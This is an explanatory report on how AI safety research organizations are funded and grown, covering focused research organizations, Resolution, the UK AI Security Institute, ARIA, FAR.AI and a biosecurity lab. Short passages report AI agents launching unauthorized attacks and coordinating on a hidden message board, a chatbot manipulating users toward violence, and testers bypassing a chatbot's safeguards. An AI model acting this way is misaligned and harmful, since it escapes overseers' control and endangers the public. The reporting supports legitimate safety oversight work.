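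Janelia's long timescale would be the hardest feature for an AI safety campus to copy. Before Janelia had produced much, Rubin told The Scientist that it might take five years to know whether a project was going in the right direction and ten to know whether it had achieved anything. On that schedule, an alignment campus founded in 2027 would not know whether its first projects were going in the right direction until 2032, or whether they had achieved anything until 2037. Even by 2032, much of what the campus had learned might concern obsolete models.

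A donor could avoid much of this wait by starting as Paul Allen did, with one well-defined product, three-year contracts and no promise of an institute afterwards. A team hired in 2027 to build a shared dataset or a set of testing tools could finish by 2030. If the team did well, the donor could keep its engineers and managers together and hire independent researchers to work alongside them. Other researchers would still have the dataset or tools even if, by then, AI had made the next project unnecessary or the donor's shares had collapsed.

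## What focused research organizations have delivered since 2021

Convergent Research is a nonprofit that founds and oversees FROs in many fields, each roughly comparable to Paul Allen's atlas project. Adam Marblestone, who helped devise the FRO, co-founded Convergent with Anastasia Gamick in 2021. Schmidt Futures (2021), a philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced Convergent as the first project of a new network. Convergent has since launched ten FROs in the United States and two in Britain.

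Convergent Research has also raised almost $400 million from more than 30 funders, according to its *About us* page. That averages $33 million to $40 million per FRO, depending on whether the British ones are counted, though some of the money probably pays for Convergent's own work. The funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (listed under its old name, Open Philanthropy), so major AI safety funders have already backed FROs.

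Several FROs have made tools that outsiders use, most clearly in mathematics. But almost all the evidence comes from Convergent and its staff, and nobody has compared the results with what ordinary grants of the same size would have achieved.

### How Convergent starts and ends an FRO

Convergent looks for projects by asking scientists what their field lacks. It holds workshops, hires fellows and pays for white papers. Its founders explain in their field notes for Issues in Science and Technology that scientists rarely plan an FRO unless they see a real chance of funding, because they have experiments to do and papers to write. Convergent therefore talks to funders while it is looking for projects. It prefers tools that many later inventions would depend on.

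Before an FRO launches, Convergent helps the founders plan the technical work, write a budget and raise money, according to Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations*. Once it is running, Convergent sits on its board, deals with its funders, handles some of its administration and helps to replace executives or change strategy when necessary. Outside reviewers also check its progress.

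Convergent asks each team to plan from the start for what happens to its work after the project ends. The founders call the main options ".org" (a lasting foundation), ".gov" (a state-supported service) and ".com" (a company). A tool could also become part of a larger project, such as a national effort to map the brain. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help with this handover. Marblestone said in a December 2025 interview with FAS, *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, that a small number of FROs had already become new nonprofits, but he did not name them.

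This arrangement gives new directors experienced help, but it also gives Convergent roles that can conflict. Convergent holds teams to their plans, helps them argue for changing those plans, raises money for them and tells the public how well they are doing. A donor who relied on Convergent's judgement would want some reviewers who report directly to the donor.

### The American portfolio

The American FROs work in fields ranging from astronomy to immunology. The aims below come mostly from Convergent Research's *Ecosystem*, and the results from Marblestone's interview and other accounts by FRO staff.

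| FRO | Started | Aim | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivarium | 2021 | Make little-studied microbes easier to work with | Software that predicts growing conditions from a genome |
| E11 Bio | 2021 or 2022 | Map the brain's wiring far more cheaply | A new method, tried on part of a mouse brain |
| Forest Neurotech | 2023 | Read and influence brain activity with ultrasound | A miniature scanner, now in human studies |
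| Lean FRO | 2023 | Improve software that checks mathematical proofs | Use by Google DeepMind and AI start-ups |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | 2023 | Measure proteins on a much larger scale | 27-fold improvement |
| [C]Worthy | By 2025 | Build tools to assess carbon removal in the ocean | A global atlas of one removal method |
| EvE Bio | By 2025 | Map which drugs act on which biological targets | The largest such dataset |
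| Imprint | By 2025 | Find hidden causes of chronic disease in immune memory | None on Marblestone's list |
| Dragonfly | By 2025 | Observe the brighter parts of the cosmic web | None on Marblestone's list |
| CHI-FRO | By 2025 | Build standard computer models of the human mind | None on Marblestone's list |

Budgets for individual FROs are harder to find than the average budget. FAS reported that in 2023 Convergent received commitments of $50 million for two new FROs, or about $25 million each.

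No American FRO seems to have closed. Convergent Research (2026) said in April that it had launched ten in the United States, and its website still lists ten. Staying open is limited evidence of success, because an FRO with several years of funding can miss its aim and stay open. The sample is also small, and if each FRO had a 10% chance of closing early, all ten would survive about a third of the time.

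Cultivarium, EvE Bio and [C]Worthy fit the model well, because other scientists can use part of a dataset or an early version of some software. EvE Bio tests approved drugs for unintended targets, which could explain side effects or suggest new uses. [C]Worthy's atlas shows how well ocean alkalinity enhancement would work in different places. This method adds alkaline material to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. CarbonPlan, an established nonprofit, helps [C]Worthy package and distribute its models. These are real products, but a dataset's size doesn't show how many people have learned from it.

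### How far E11 Bio has got

E11 Bio wants to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Researchers make these maps by following the thin branches of each nerve cell through a block of tissue. They have usually done this with electron microscopes and software, and correcting the software's mistakes takes a great deal of human work. E11's method, PRISM, uses light microscopes, which are simpler.

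According to MIT Media Lab, E11 previewed PRISM in 2024 and used it to map part of the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. This is still a very long way from mapping a whole brain. Norman (2025), the chief executive of Forest Neurotech, was more optimistic when E11 presented the technology more fully, writing that E11 was "well on their way to mapping every neuron in the brain".

In autumn 2025, Convergent's founders still described the hundredfold saving as a goal for E11. That December, Marblestone said E11's methods could help make mapping whole mammalian brains affordable. E11 has a working method but has not shown that it makes brain mapping a hundred times cheaper. If E11 takes the full seven years, it has until 2028 or 2029.

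The fairest test would be to compare the full cost of a finished cubic millimetre, including the time people spend correcting it, with the cost when E11 began. Cheaper microscopes alone could not produce the saving. If imaging made up half the cost, even free imaging would only halve the total.

### Parallel Squared's 27-fold gain

The Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the study of large numbers of proteins at once. Scientists identify the proteins in a sample with an expensive machine called a mass spectrometer, and the institute has developed ways to run many labelled samples through it together. According to the field notes, this increases the number of samples nearly 30-fold. Marblestone instead described a 27-fold improvement in "cost-performance".

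When more samples share a run, the cost per sample may fall by much less than the number of samples rises, because each one still has to be prepared. If the machine accounts for 80% of the cost of analysing a sample and preparation for the other 20%, sharing the machine among 27 samples cuts its part to 3% of the original cost, while preparation stays at 20%. Each sample then costs 23% of what it did before, which makes the analysis about four times cheaper. Scientists would also want to know whether the faster method detects as many proteins, and as reliably.

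Even a fourfold saving would be valuable to a field that needs thousands of samples. This result is also the easiest in the portfolio for outsiders to check, because any well-equipped laboratory can run the same samples both ways.

### Lean and the AI companies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. In its early surveys, Convergent identified Lean as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's work. It has since become more important for AI, because a model can produce a convincing but wrong proof, which Lean can reject automatically.

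Google DeepMind used Lean for AlphaProof, a system that helped it reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, a first for AI. According to Marblestone, by the end of 2025 FRO software had "underpinned new industries like AI for math" and helped give rise to some companies worth more than $1 billion.

Lean is probably the portfolio's greatest success, but it is hard to say how much credit the FRO deserves. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, ten years before the FRO existed, though MIT Media Lab mistakenly writes that the FRO released the language in 2024. Volunteers built most of Lean's library of mathematics, and the FRO gave Lean a full-time team to improve it. An evaluation would have to estimate how much slower or less reliable Lean would be if Microsoft and the volunteers had carried on alone.

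Convergent's decision to back Lean still looks good in hindsight, because it came before there was much of an industry around Lean. Companies in that industry now have reasons to pay for Lean themselves. Their money would solve the problem of who maintains the software after the FRO ends, but the prospect of it also weakens the case for more charitable funding.

Lean could also be useful for AI safety. Convergent's founders point out that AI could make software more secure by helping to prove theorems about it. For some of The Great Refactor's libraries, proofs could show whether the old and new code match where testing cannot, although somebody would first have to state exactly what each library should do.

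### Forest Neurotech and its commercial successor

Forest Neurotech is the clearest case of an FRO leading to a company. Norman co-founded it in 2023 to develop his Caltech research on ultrasound brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain to a machine. Most existing interfaces use electrodes, which pick up electrical signals from nearby nerve cells and reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound can reach several centimetres, but it detects brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow.

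Forest saved months by using an ultrasound chip from Butterfly Network instead of designing its own. The resulting device, Forest 1, can image and stimulate the brain. Forest Neurotech's *Ultrasound Technology* describes it as a research scanner smaller than a standard key fob. By early 2026, about three years after Forest started, a miniature Forest device was in an early safety trial in Britain, according to *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*.

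In January 2026, Norman and another Forest co-founder, Tyson Aflalo, founded Merge Labs with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others. The company will also develop ultrasound interfaces. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that Merge raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others. This is five times the budget of the largest FROs and more than 60% of what Convergent has raised for its whole portfolio.

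Norman had started thinking about a company while at Forest, and Core Memory's reporter introduced him to Altman around September 2024, about a year after Forest began. It is unclear whether he and Aflalo have formally left Forest. Convergent Research's undated profile, *Sumner Norman*, still lists him as Forest's chief executive, but he could hardly run both organizations full time.

Commercialization was always one of the planned endings, and Marblestone had told FAS a few weeks earlier to expect the first major spin-outs soon. If Merge succeeds and researchers can still get Forest's scanner, the donors will have got more than they paid for. If Forest loses its leaders before many laboratories use the scanner, the donors will mainly have paid for the early work of a company that attracted investors easily, though those investors might not have been interested without Forest's results. Merge's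 plan also depends on proteins that make nerve cells easier to detect with ultrasound, and much of that research comes from a Caltech laboratory rather than Forest.

An FRO in AI safety could face a more awkward version of this problem. If it built a good tool for testing models, the most likely buyers would be the companies whose models it tested. Donors could require that the tool stay open to everyone, no matter who later employs its inventors. They could not stop the inventors from leaving, so they would also need to know who could take over their work.

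### What the founders learned

Convergent's founders first modeled their milestones on those of DARPA, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. They found that teams could not set the right goals years in advance and learned most from experiments that failed. An FRO now has a fixed long-term aim, intermediate goals that can change, and short-term goals that the team revises several times a year. At go/no-go points, the team tests whether the idea behind the project still holds and can abandon it if not.

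Flexible goals are sensible for research, but they make failure harder to see, because a team that can change its goals can usually meet them. Funders should be much less flexible about the go/no-go points than about the rest. For The Great Refactor, one such point might be whether maintainers agree to adopt the first ten translated libraries, since translating another thousand would be pointless if they refused.

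Managing people was also harder than the founders expected. Some scientists struggled to make important decisions quickly, to release a product before it felt perfect or to lead a team whose members kept changing. Graduate schools rarely teach these skills. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and tells FROs to hire experienced operational and technical leaders from industry early. Sam Rodriques, who co-invented the FRO, adds that some academics have big egos, which are hard to manage. An FRO may start with enough managers, as the earlier growth model assumed, but they may still need a year or two to manage well.

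Money was hardest to raise in the middle of a project, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. But it would also like to start some projects with just enough money to find out whether a full FRO is practical. A donor could reconcile these aims by promising the whole budget at the start and releasing most of it after the first go/no-go point. Rodriques warns that secure funding tempts founders to stop publishing and talking to funders, which deprives them of useful criticism.

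FROs also have to turn their methods into something that other people will adopt, which takes partnerships and product development, whereas university scientists can often stop once they have shown that a method works. Convergent's founders define full success as a "scaled revolution" across a field, like the one that cheap DNA sequencing caused, and only Lean looks close to that so far.

The founders had worried about recruiting because FROs offer neither tenure nor shares. They now say that attracting talented people "is not an obstacle", and their staff include former heads of academic departments and cofounders of corporate laboratories. But they admit that FROs have to work hard to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid positions.

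AI safety projects would need many more people of that kind. At 10 to 30 staff each, Convergent's ten American FROs would employ 100 to 300 people. A single laboratory with 320 researchers would need more people than all ten combined, most of them from one small field. An AI researcher who joined could also be turning down shares worth millions of dollars, whereas a neuroscientist choosing between an FRO and a university may not give up much pay.

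### The British residency and AI safety

In 2025, Convergent worked with ARIA, a British government research agency, on a six-month residency. The residency is the best test so far of whether Convergent can train new founders instead of finding them one by one. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* offered participants £20,000 each for about 20 hours of work a week, so that they could keep their jobs while they planned an FRO costing £10 million to £14 million.

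More than 90 teams applied, and five took part. Four worked on coral, environmental data, ecological forecasting and connections in the brain. The fifth was developing hardware to make AI safer, according to ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*. The general idea is that chips, or secure enclosures around them, could prove facts such as where the chips are or what kind of computation they are running. If two countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each could check that the other was complying without seeing its secrets.

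The teams presented their plans in London in December 2025. *One year of Activation Partners* (Shah, 2026) reported in February that ARIA had chosen two of them for funding. The two, which did not include the AI hardware team, launched on April 21. Meridial received £14 million for a microscope system that tracks connections in the brains of living animals. Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems.

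That does not show its plan was bad, because ARIA had always intended to fund only one or two teams. Other funders were interested in similar work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* listed an FRO to build such devices among the projects it would support. But Longview expected to award only $2 million to $10 million through the whole call, at most half of what the cheapest FROs usually cost. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommended a publicly backed programme or FRO for the same purpose. Several funders can evidently be interested in a project without any of them offering to pay for most of it, which is the "funder chicken" Manifund complained about.

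Convergent says it is also considering FROs on biosecurity, cybersecurity and controlling AI systems. Lean, which began as a project for mathematicians, is the closest thing to an AI safety project in its current portfolio.

The residency took about 15 months from the call for ideas to the launch of two organizations. If each of the five teams had two founders, their stipends came to £200,000, or about 1% of the £21 million that ARIA then awarded. AI safety donors could easily copy the residency and could afford to fund more than two of the finalists.

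### How quickly could there be more?

Convergent estimates that science has 100 to 200 gaps suited to FROs, but it launched only 12 FROs between October 2021 and April 2026, or about 2.7 a year. At that rate, filling all the gaps would take 37 to 75 years. Donors who wanted to spend $1 billion a year on FROs at $35 million each would have to launch about 29 a year, more than ten times Convergent's rate.

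Convergent has been speeding up, however. It grew from two FROs to 12 in four and a half years, doubling about every 21 months. At that rate, it would reach 100 in 2031. Every new FRO needs board members and advisers who have seen one before, so Penrose's problem also applies to the parent organization.

More organizations dedicated to creating FROs would help. In autumn 2025, Convergent's founders knew of none besides their own. Founders can also start an FRO without such an organization, as Bind Research's did in Britain with initial support from a government programme. Bind Research studies disordered proteins, which are difficult drug targets because they lack a fixed shape.

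### What an independent evaluation would measure

Marblestone told MIT Media Lab in 2025 that the first tools were concrete evidence that FROs work, "because no other entity could have released these tools". An evaluation would mainly have to test this claim, which the two best-known cases make look doubtful. Lean existed at Microsoft for a decade before its FRO, and investors have given $252 million to a company that works on the same kind of interface as Forest. The FROs may have brought both technologies forward by several years, which would be very valuable, but nobody has measured whether they did.

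No one has compared FROs with grants. At the rates Watney gave for the National Institutes of Health, $400 million would pay for roughly 130 to 220 standard research grants. Some of those grants would also have produced useful tools, and they would have trained students. Convergent has had experts review all its FROs, but their reviews cannot show what other scientists would have done with the money.

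The University of Glasgow has begun a study, led by Gemma Milne, of whether FROs could strengthen British research (*Focused Research Organisations*, 2025). It should give a better account of how the first British teams worked, though it is not fully independent because Convergent's British arm is a partner.

A good evaluation would begin before the money was spent, with outside experts recording the current price and quality of whatever each FRO hoped to improve and forecasting when someone else would do the same job. Evaluators could later count how many laboratories with no connection to the tool's makers were using it, and check whether it still had users and maintainers two years after the FRO closed. Public failures would count in a funder's favour, since a funder whose projects all succeed has either been very lucky or taken little risk.

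The proposals that narrowly missed funding would make a useful comparison group. Evaluators could find out whether those teams built their tools anyway, perhaps at a university or in a start-up. The three unfunded British teams are too few on their own, but evaluators could add finalists from NSF's X-Labs and other competitions.

Marblestone thinks FROs need about ten years before anyone can judge them, which for the first ones means 2031. AI safety donors will have to decide whether to fund FROs before then. If they have more good proposals than money, they could choose by lottery among those they rate about equally, which would make it much fairer to compare funded teams with rejected ones. But they may soon have more money than proposals. There would then be no rejected teams to compare, and forecasts made before each launch would matter more.

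## New AI safety organizations as direct tests

FROs in biology and mathematics provide only indirect evidence of how a new AI safety institution would turn out. Governments and donors have founded or enlarged several safety organizations since 2023, and these provide direct evidence. One funder also cancelled a new organization before choosing anyone to run it. Most of these organizations need the same scarce, experienced researchers as a larger laboratory would.

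### Six weeks to a $160 million grant

Resolution is a nonprofit that studies how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Two weeks later, it changed its name because a former colleague had just launched a start-up called Sequent (Irving, *We're changing our name*).

Three of its seven founders came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), including Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other four came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured university post to join it.

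In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, so the two sides must have started talking before the public launch. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

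By comparison, NSF took about a year to choose seven X-Labs teams for trial awards of at most $1.5 million each. Coefficient probably moved so fast because Irving was already well known and the two groups had worked together. Coefficient would need longer to judge a team it didn't know.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028. At The Great Refactor's average cost per person, 80 staff would cost about $36 million a year, so its firmly committed funding would last about three years. Heavy spending on computing would use it up sooner, although Resolution does not plan any large training runs.

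The conditions on the remaining $52 million are tied to Resolution's growth rather than its research results. This avoids pushing scientists towards low-risk projects, as strict early milestones might. But it gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly, which Penrose's theory suggests could slow its later growth.

### Why Resolution wants to be large

In its launch post, Resolution argues that small nonprofits working on alignment theory have not yet changed how companies train their most powerful models. It gives several reasons why a larger organization might do better.

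One benefit of working in a single organization is that different lines of research can fill gaps in each other. If separate organizations share ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have about six exchanges. People in the same building could have that many in a week. But Resolution also employs people remotely in London, Melbourne and elsewhere, so it will get only part of this benefit.

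Security is a better argument for size. AI companies no longer release all their best models widely, and they may refuse to share the unreleased ones with outsiders who cannot protect them. If adequate security costs $5 million a year, it would take up about 14% of the budget of an organization with 80 staff, but 55% for one with 20.

Resolution also wants AI to do much of its research, which requires engineers to build the systems and a lot of money for computing. It originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and was preparing to ask for at least ten times as much if the early work succeeded. It expects one large organization to raise such sums more easily than several small ones. That is probably true, but donors who want several independent groups could fund them.

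To keep some of the advantages of small groups, Resolution will have a handful of research directors who choose their own research, hire their own staff and report to Irving. In the earlier growth model, 80 researchers need 15 managers. If all seven founders could manage researchers and each manager could train another in 18 months, Resolution would have 15 managers after about 20 months. That makes its two-year plan barely feasible, and some founders may be better at research than management.

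### A portfolio of uncertain research

Irving told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that Resolution would start with six areas: learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy, the "personas" that models adopt, and scalable oversight, which means using AI to help supervise stronger AI. He does not expect all of them to work and thinks success in one might be enough.

If each area had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%. But the areas share some risks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives too soon for any of them to help, and each has a 20% chance of success otherwise. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 37%.

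Resolution hopes to solve problems like those in scalable oversight. One proposal is to have two AI models debate a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems. She fixed several flaws in the rules, but a dishonest debater could still give an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and the judge might then believe it. Irving says that nobody has a good solution and that other methods of scalable oversight could have the same problem.

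Resolution thinks theoretical research is well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof. Its launch post cited AI's recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, as a sign that automating such research had become possible. But a correct proof about a simplified model may not apply to a real one, and researchers still have to decide which theorems are worth proving. Resolution admits that AI's mistakes in such judgements could be very hard to catch, and it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

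Resolution also plans to count the discovery of obstacles as success. This is reasonable, since proof that a popular safety method fails could persuade a company to drop the method. But it makes the organization's failure harder to recognize, because any unsolved problem can be presented as an obstacle. A funder could ask how many of its results had led an AI company to change or test a training method, which is how Irving hopes they will be used.

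Irving's own forecast makes the schedule very tight. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Resolution would reach its planned size in mid-2028, leaving it little more than a year at that size, and possibly no time at all.

### Who has joined so far

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named five researchers Resolution has hired as a team to study the basic theory of how minds form concepts, make decisions and trust one another. They continue a research tradition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit. Hiring people with a shared background is a sensible way to grow because they have less to learn about working together.

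The team does not share all of Resolution's aims. Gillen thinks that most AI safety work, including the team's own, is unlikely to help much if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. He also worried that automating alignment research might speed up AI development in general, although his best guess is that Resolution will avoid this. Research directors with real autonomy will bring in such disagreements, and Resolution has said it wants a variety of approaches.

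Resolution acknowledges that the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organizations already makes it hard to spend money, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so it will do little at first to train replacements. If half of its 80 staff came from other safety groups, the field would gain 40 people, minus any those groups could not replace.

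Resolution has some ways to limit the damage. The grant includes a small budget for supporting other groups, and Irving wants to recruit mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who are new to alignment. Resolution's advertisement for its philosophy team, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, invites applicants who are changing fields to explain why. Gillen's team also plans to hire interns and junior researchers eventually.

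Resolution launched in June 2026, and its public record is mostly plans and appointments. Irving thinks that if the mathematics is fairly simple, some problems could take six months to a year to solve. A lack of research results would therefore not be a bad sign until about mid-2027 at the earliest.

### Three years of the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a longer record. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it now tests models before companies release them. In May 2024, it announced that it was opening a San Francisco office to recruit more people. It has set itself up to work like a start-up within the civil service, and has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

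A government can therefore build a capable technical team in a few years, though AISI, like everyone else, has struggled with a shortage of senior researchers. Irving said it found talented junior people much more easily. When he arrived, he thought AISI was slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind, partly because it was small. It became a little more bureaucratic as it grew.

Much of AISI's work is trying to make models misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four staff members persuading a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax weapons. The chatbot refused at first, so they used an algorithm they had designed to get around its safeguards. AISI tells companies about such weaknesses so they can fix them before release. Its alignment team also ran a £30 million programme of outside research.

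The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to the UK government, no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That result was out of date within a year. By October 2026, AISI was investigating why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supply chain without permission, in an incident involving AISI's own testing.

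Irving also found that foreign governments paid more attention to research by METR and other nonprofits when AISI presented it alongside its own. A private laboratory might do equally good research but have less influence on policy. This is a reason for donors to support government institutes as well as start new nonprofits, though donors cannot control what a government does with its institute.

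AISI's leadership has changed a lot in 2026. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* listed Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in February. Irving and at least two colleagues then left to found Resolution. In September, chief technology officer Jade Leung became vice-chair and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

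Irving says he left because his partner was better off in the United States, so AISI might have lost him anyway. But Resolution's fast start depended on people the British government had spent years bringing together. A donor who founds several laboratories this way could weaken the institutions that test AI models for the public.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) warned that political support for AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a British think tank to help defend the institute. But in October the UK government promised AISI another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts this at $161 million, almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant.

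AISI's purpose remains unsettled despite its funding. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If it became a regulator, it could demand access, but companies might share less than they do now.

### The nonprofit that ARIA decided not to fund

ARIA, the British agency behind the FRO residency, also tried to create a safety institution. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to use powerful AI to build narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited applications for £18 million to develop the machine learning this would require. The money would go to a single nonprofit, probably a new one, for work in 2026 and 2027.

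Applicants needed world-class cybersecurity, promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and a board devoted to the interests of humanity. They could write up to ten pages on their technical plans and up to 40 on how they would run the organization. According to the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

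Applications were due on October 1, and ARIA expected to choose a winner in November, but it stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose AI would soon supply many of the capabilities that the nonprofit would have developed.

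Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, but he hadn't thought of stopping so late in the process. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed.

### How AI progress shortens a project's useful life

Any project that takes years to build something AI could soon provide faces the same risk. The table shows the chance that a project's result will still be needed when the project is finished, under three assumptions about the chance each year that general-purpose AI makes the result unnecessary.

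| Yearly chance of becoming unnecessary | Still needed after 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 25% | 56% | 42% | 24% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

At a risk of 25% a year, ARIA's two-year project would have had a slightly better than even chance of remaining useful, and a seven-year FRO about one chance in eight. The risk is lower for projects that produce things better models do not provide, such as measurements of the physical world or the independence of an outside evaluator. A project can also reduce the risk by releasing useful parts early, as the Human Genome Project did.

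Given Dalrymple's forecast, cancelling was good management. ARIA had paid for a few months of planning but had not awarded the £18 million. The Superconducting Super Collider, by contrast, had cost about $2 billion before Congress cancelled it. A funder that cancels this early saves money and spares staff from leaving other jobs for a project that may soon close.

The applicants still lost time and effort. Some had presumably written long proposals, asked other funders for conditional promises and lined up people to hire. If ARIA often cancelled competitions this late, good teams might stop applying. A donor could reduce this problem by paying all finalists for their time.

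ARIA may also have given up an organizational experiment that better AI could not replace. It wanted the new nonprofit to set an example in governance and security, and most of the application was about those subjects. Dalrymple's explanation deals with the technical half of the plan. A smaller grant might have kept that experiment going with a different research agenda.

Dalrymple's technical forecast looks sound so far. ARIA now expects groups of ordinary AI agents to write and verify software using tools from another part of the programme. It has dropped a planned competition for applications such as energy networks, let existing projects finish and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. New security teams will work in eight-week cycles, which makes it much easier to change course.

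Resolution reflects nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It was founded because AI had become good enough to help with research. The two decisions are compatible because ARIA's nonprofit would have developed capabilities that AI companies were already pursuing, whereas Irving says the companies do hardly any alignment theory. If the companies built large theory teams, much of the case for Resolution would disappear too.

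### How much can outside evaluators take on?

Existing nonprofits can also expand, or take on urgent work at short notice. The inquiry into OpenAI's July 2026 incident gives a rough measure of their capacity. Three people from Redwood and METR spent six days at OpenAI, a total of 18 person-days. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents on the message board numbered about 67 per person-day, far too many for the investigators to study each one closely without software.

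At The Great Refactor's average cost per person, the inquiry's 18 working days would cost about $36,000. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, a thousand times as much. The inquiry was therefore small for lack of suitable people rather than money. They have to understand the technology, have the trust of both the company and the public, and be able to leave their other work immediately. One of the inquiry's three members was Redwood's chief scientist.

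If an inquiry of this size took place every two weeks, the time on site would equal only about two full-time jobs. But incidents are irregular, and two serious ones in the same week would require twice as many senior people at once. Donors could pay evaluators to keep a few experienced staff free for emergencies, as fire services do, though researchers might not want to spend much of the year on standby.

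FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2022, is trying to expand more broadly. It raised more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). In January 2026 it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. That would be much faster than its earlier growth, which took about four years to reach 15, and somewhat faster than the 18-month doubling in the growth model. It was also starting a technical policy research division and a programme to train at least 20 fellows a year, which would also need supervisors.

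Unlike Resolution, FAR.AI has several large funders and plans to train newcomers. It can also point to a change in a company's product. Founders Pledge reports that FAR.AI found Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for such material. Google then built its own tests and cut how often Gemini complied on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI's longer-term goal of "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 would be much harder for a funder to check.

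Founders Pledge describes the American, British and European government bodies that test AI as small teams that must expand quickly and rely on outside experts even for basic duties. It gave FAR.AI $500,000 for manipulation tests that the EU's AI Office could use. An evaluator may find it easier to fulfil a contract for one set of tests than to double in size.

### A biosecurity laboratory without a director

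In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The lab is part of a larger package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Like The Great Refactor, the lab would guard against the misuse of AI.

The headline funding for the UK's AI biosecurity laboratory is £300 million, but only £100 million is public money. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI will supply £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits cannot pay for salaries or rent, may cost the companies less than their face value, and tie the laboratory to its suppliers' products.

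The government did not name a director, a site or a starting date, or say how many years the £100 million would cover. At The Great Refactor's cost per person, the money would support about 59 staff for five years if none of it went to biological laboratories. Several public health and defence bodies will take part, which should help with data and expertise but gives the director more partners to deal with.

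### Founding teams and funding

| Organization | New money | Who would lead it when the money was announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $108 million is firm | Seven founders, already working | Hiring |
| AISI | £120 million | An established staff with new leaders | Testing and publishing |
| ARIA's nonprofit | £18 million | To be chosen by competition | Cancelled |
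| FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Existing leaders | Expanding |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in kind | Nobody named | Announced |

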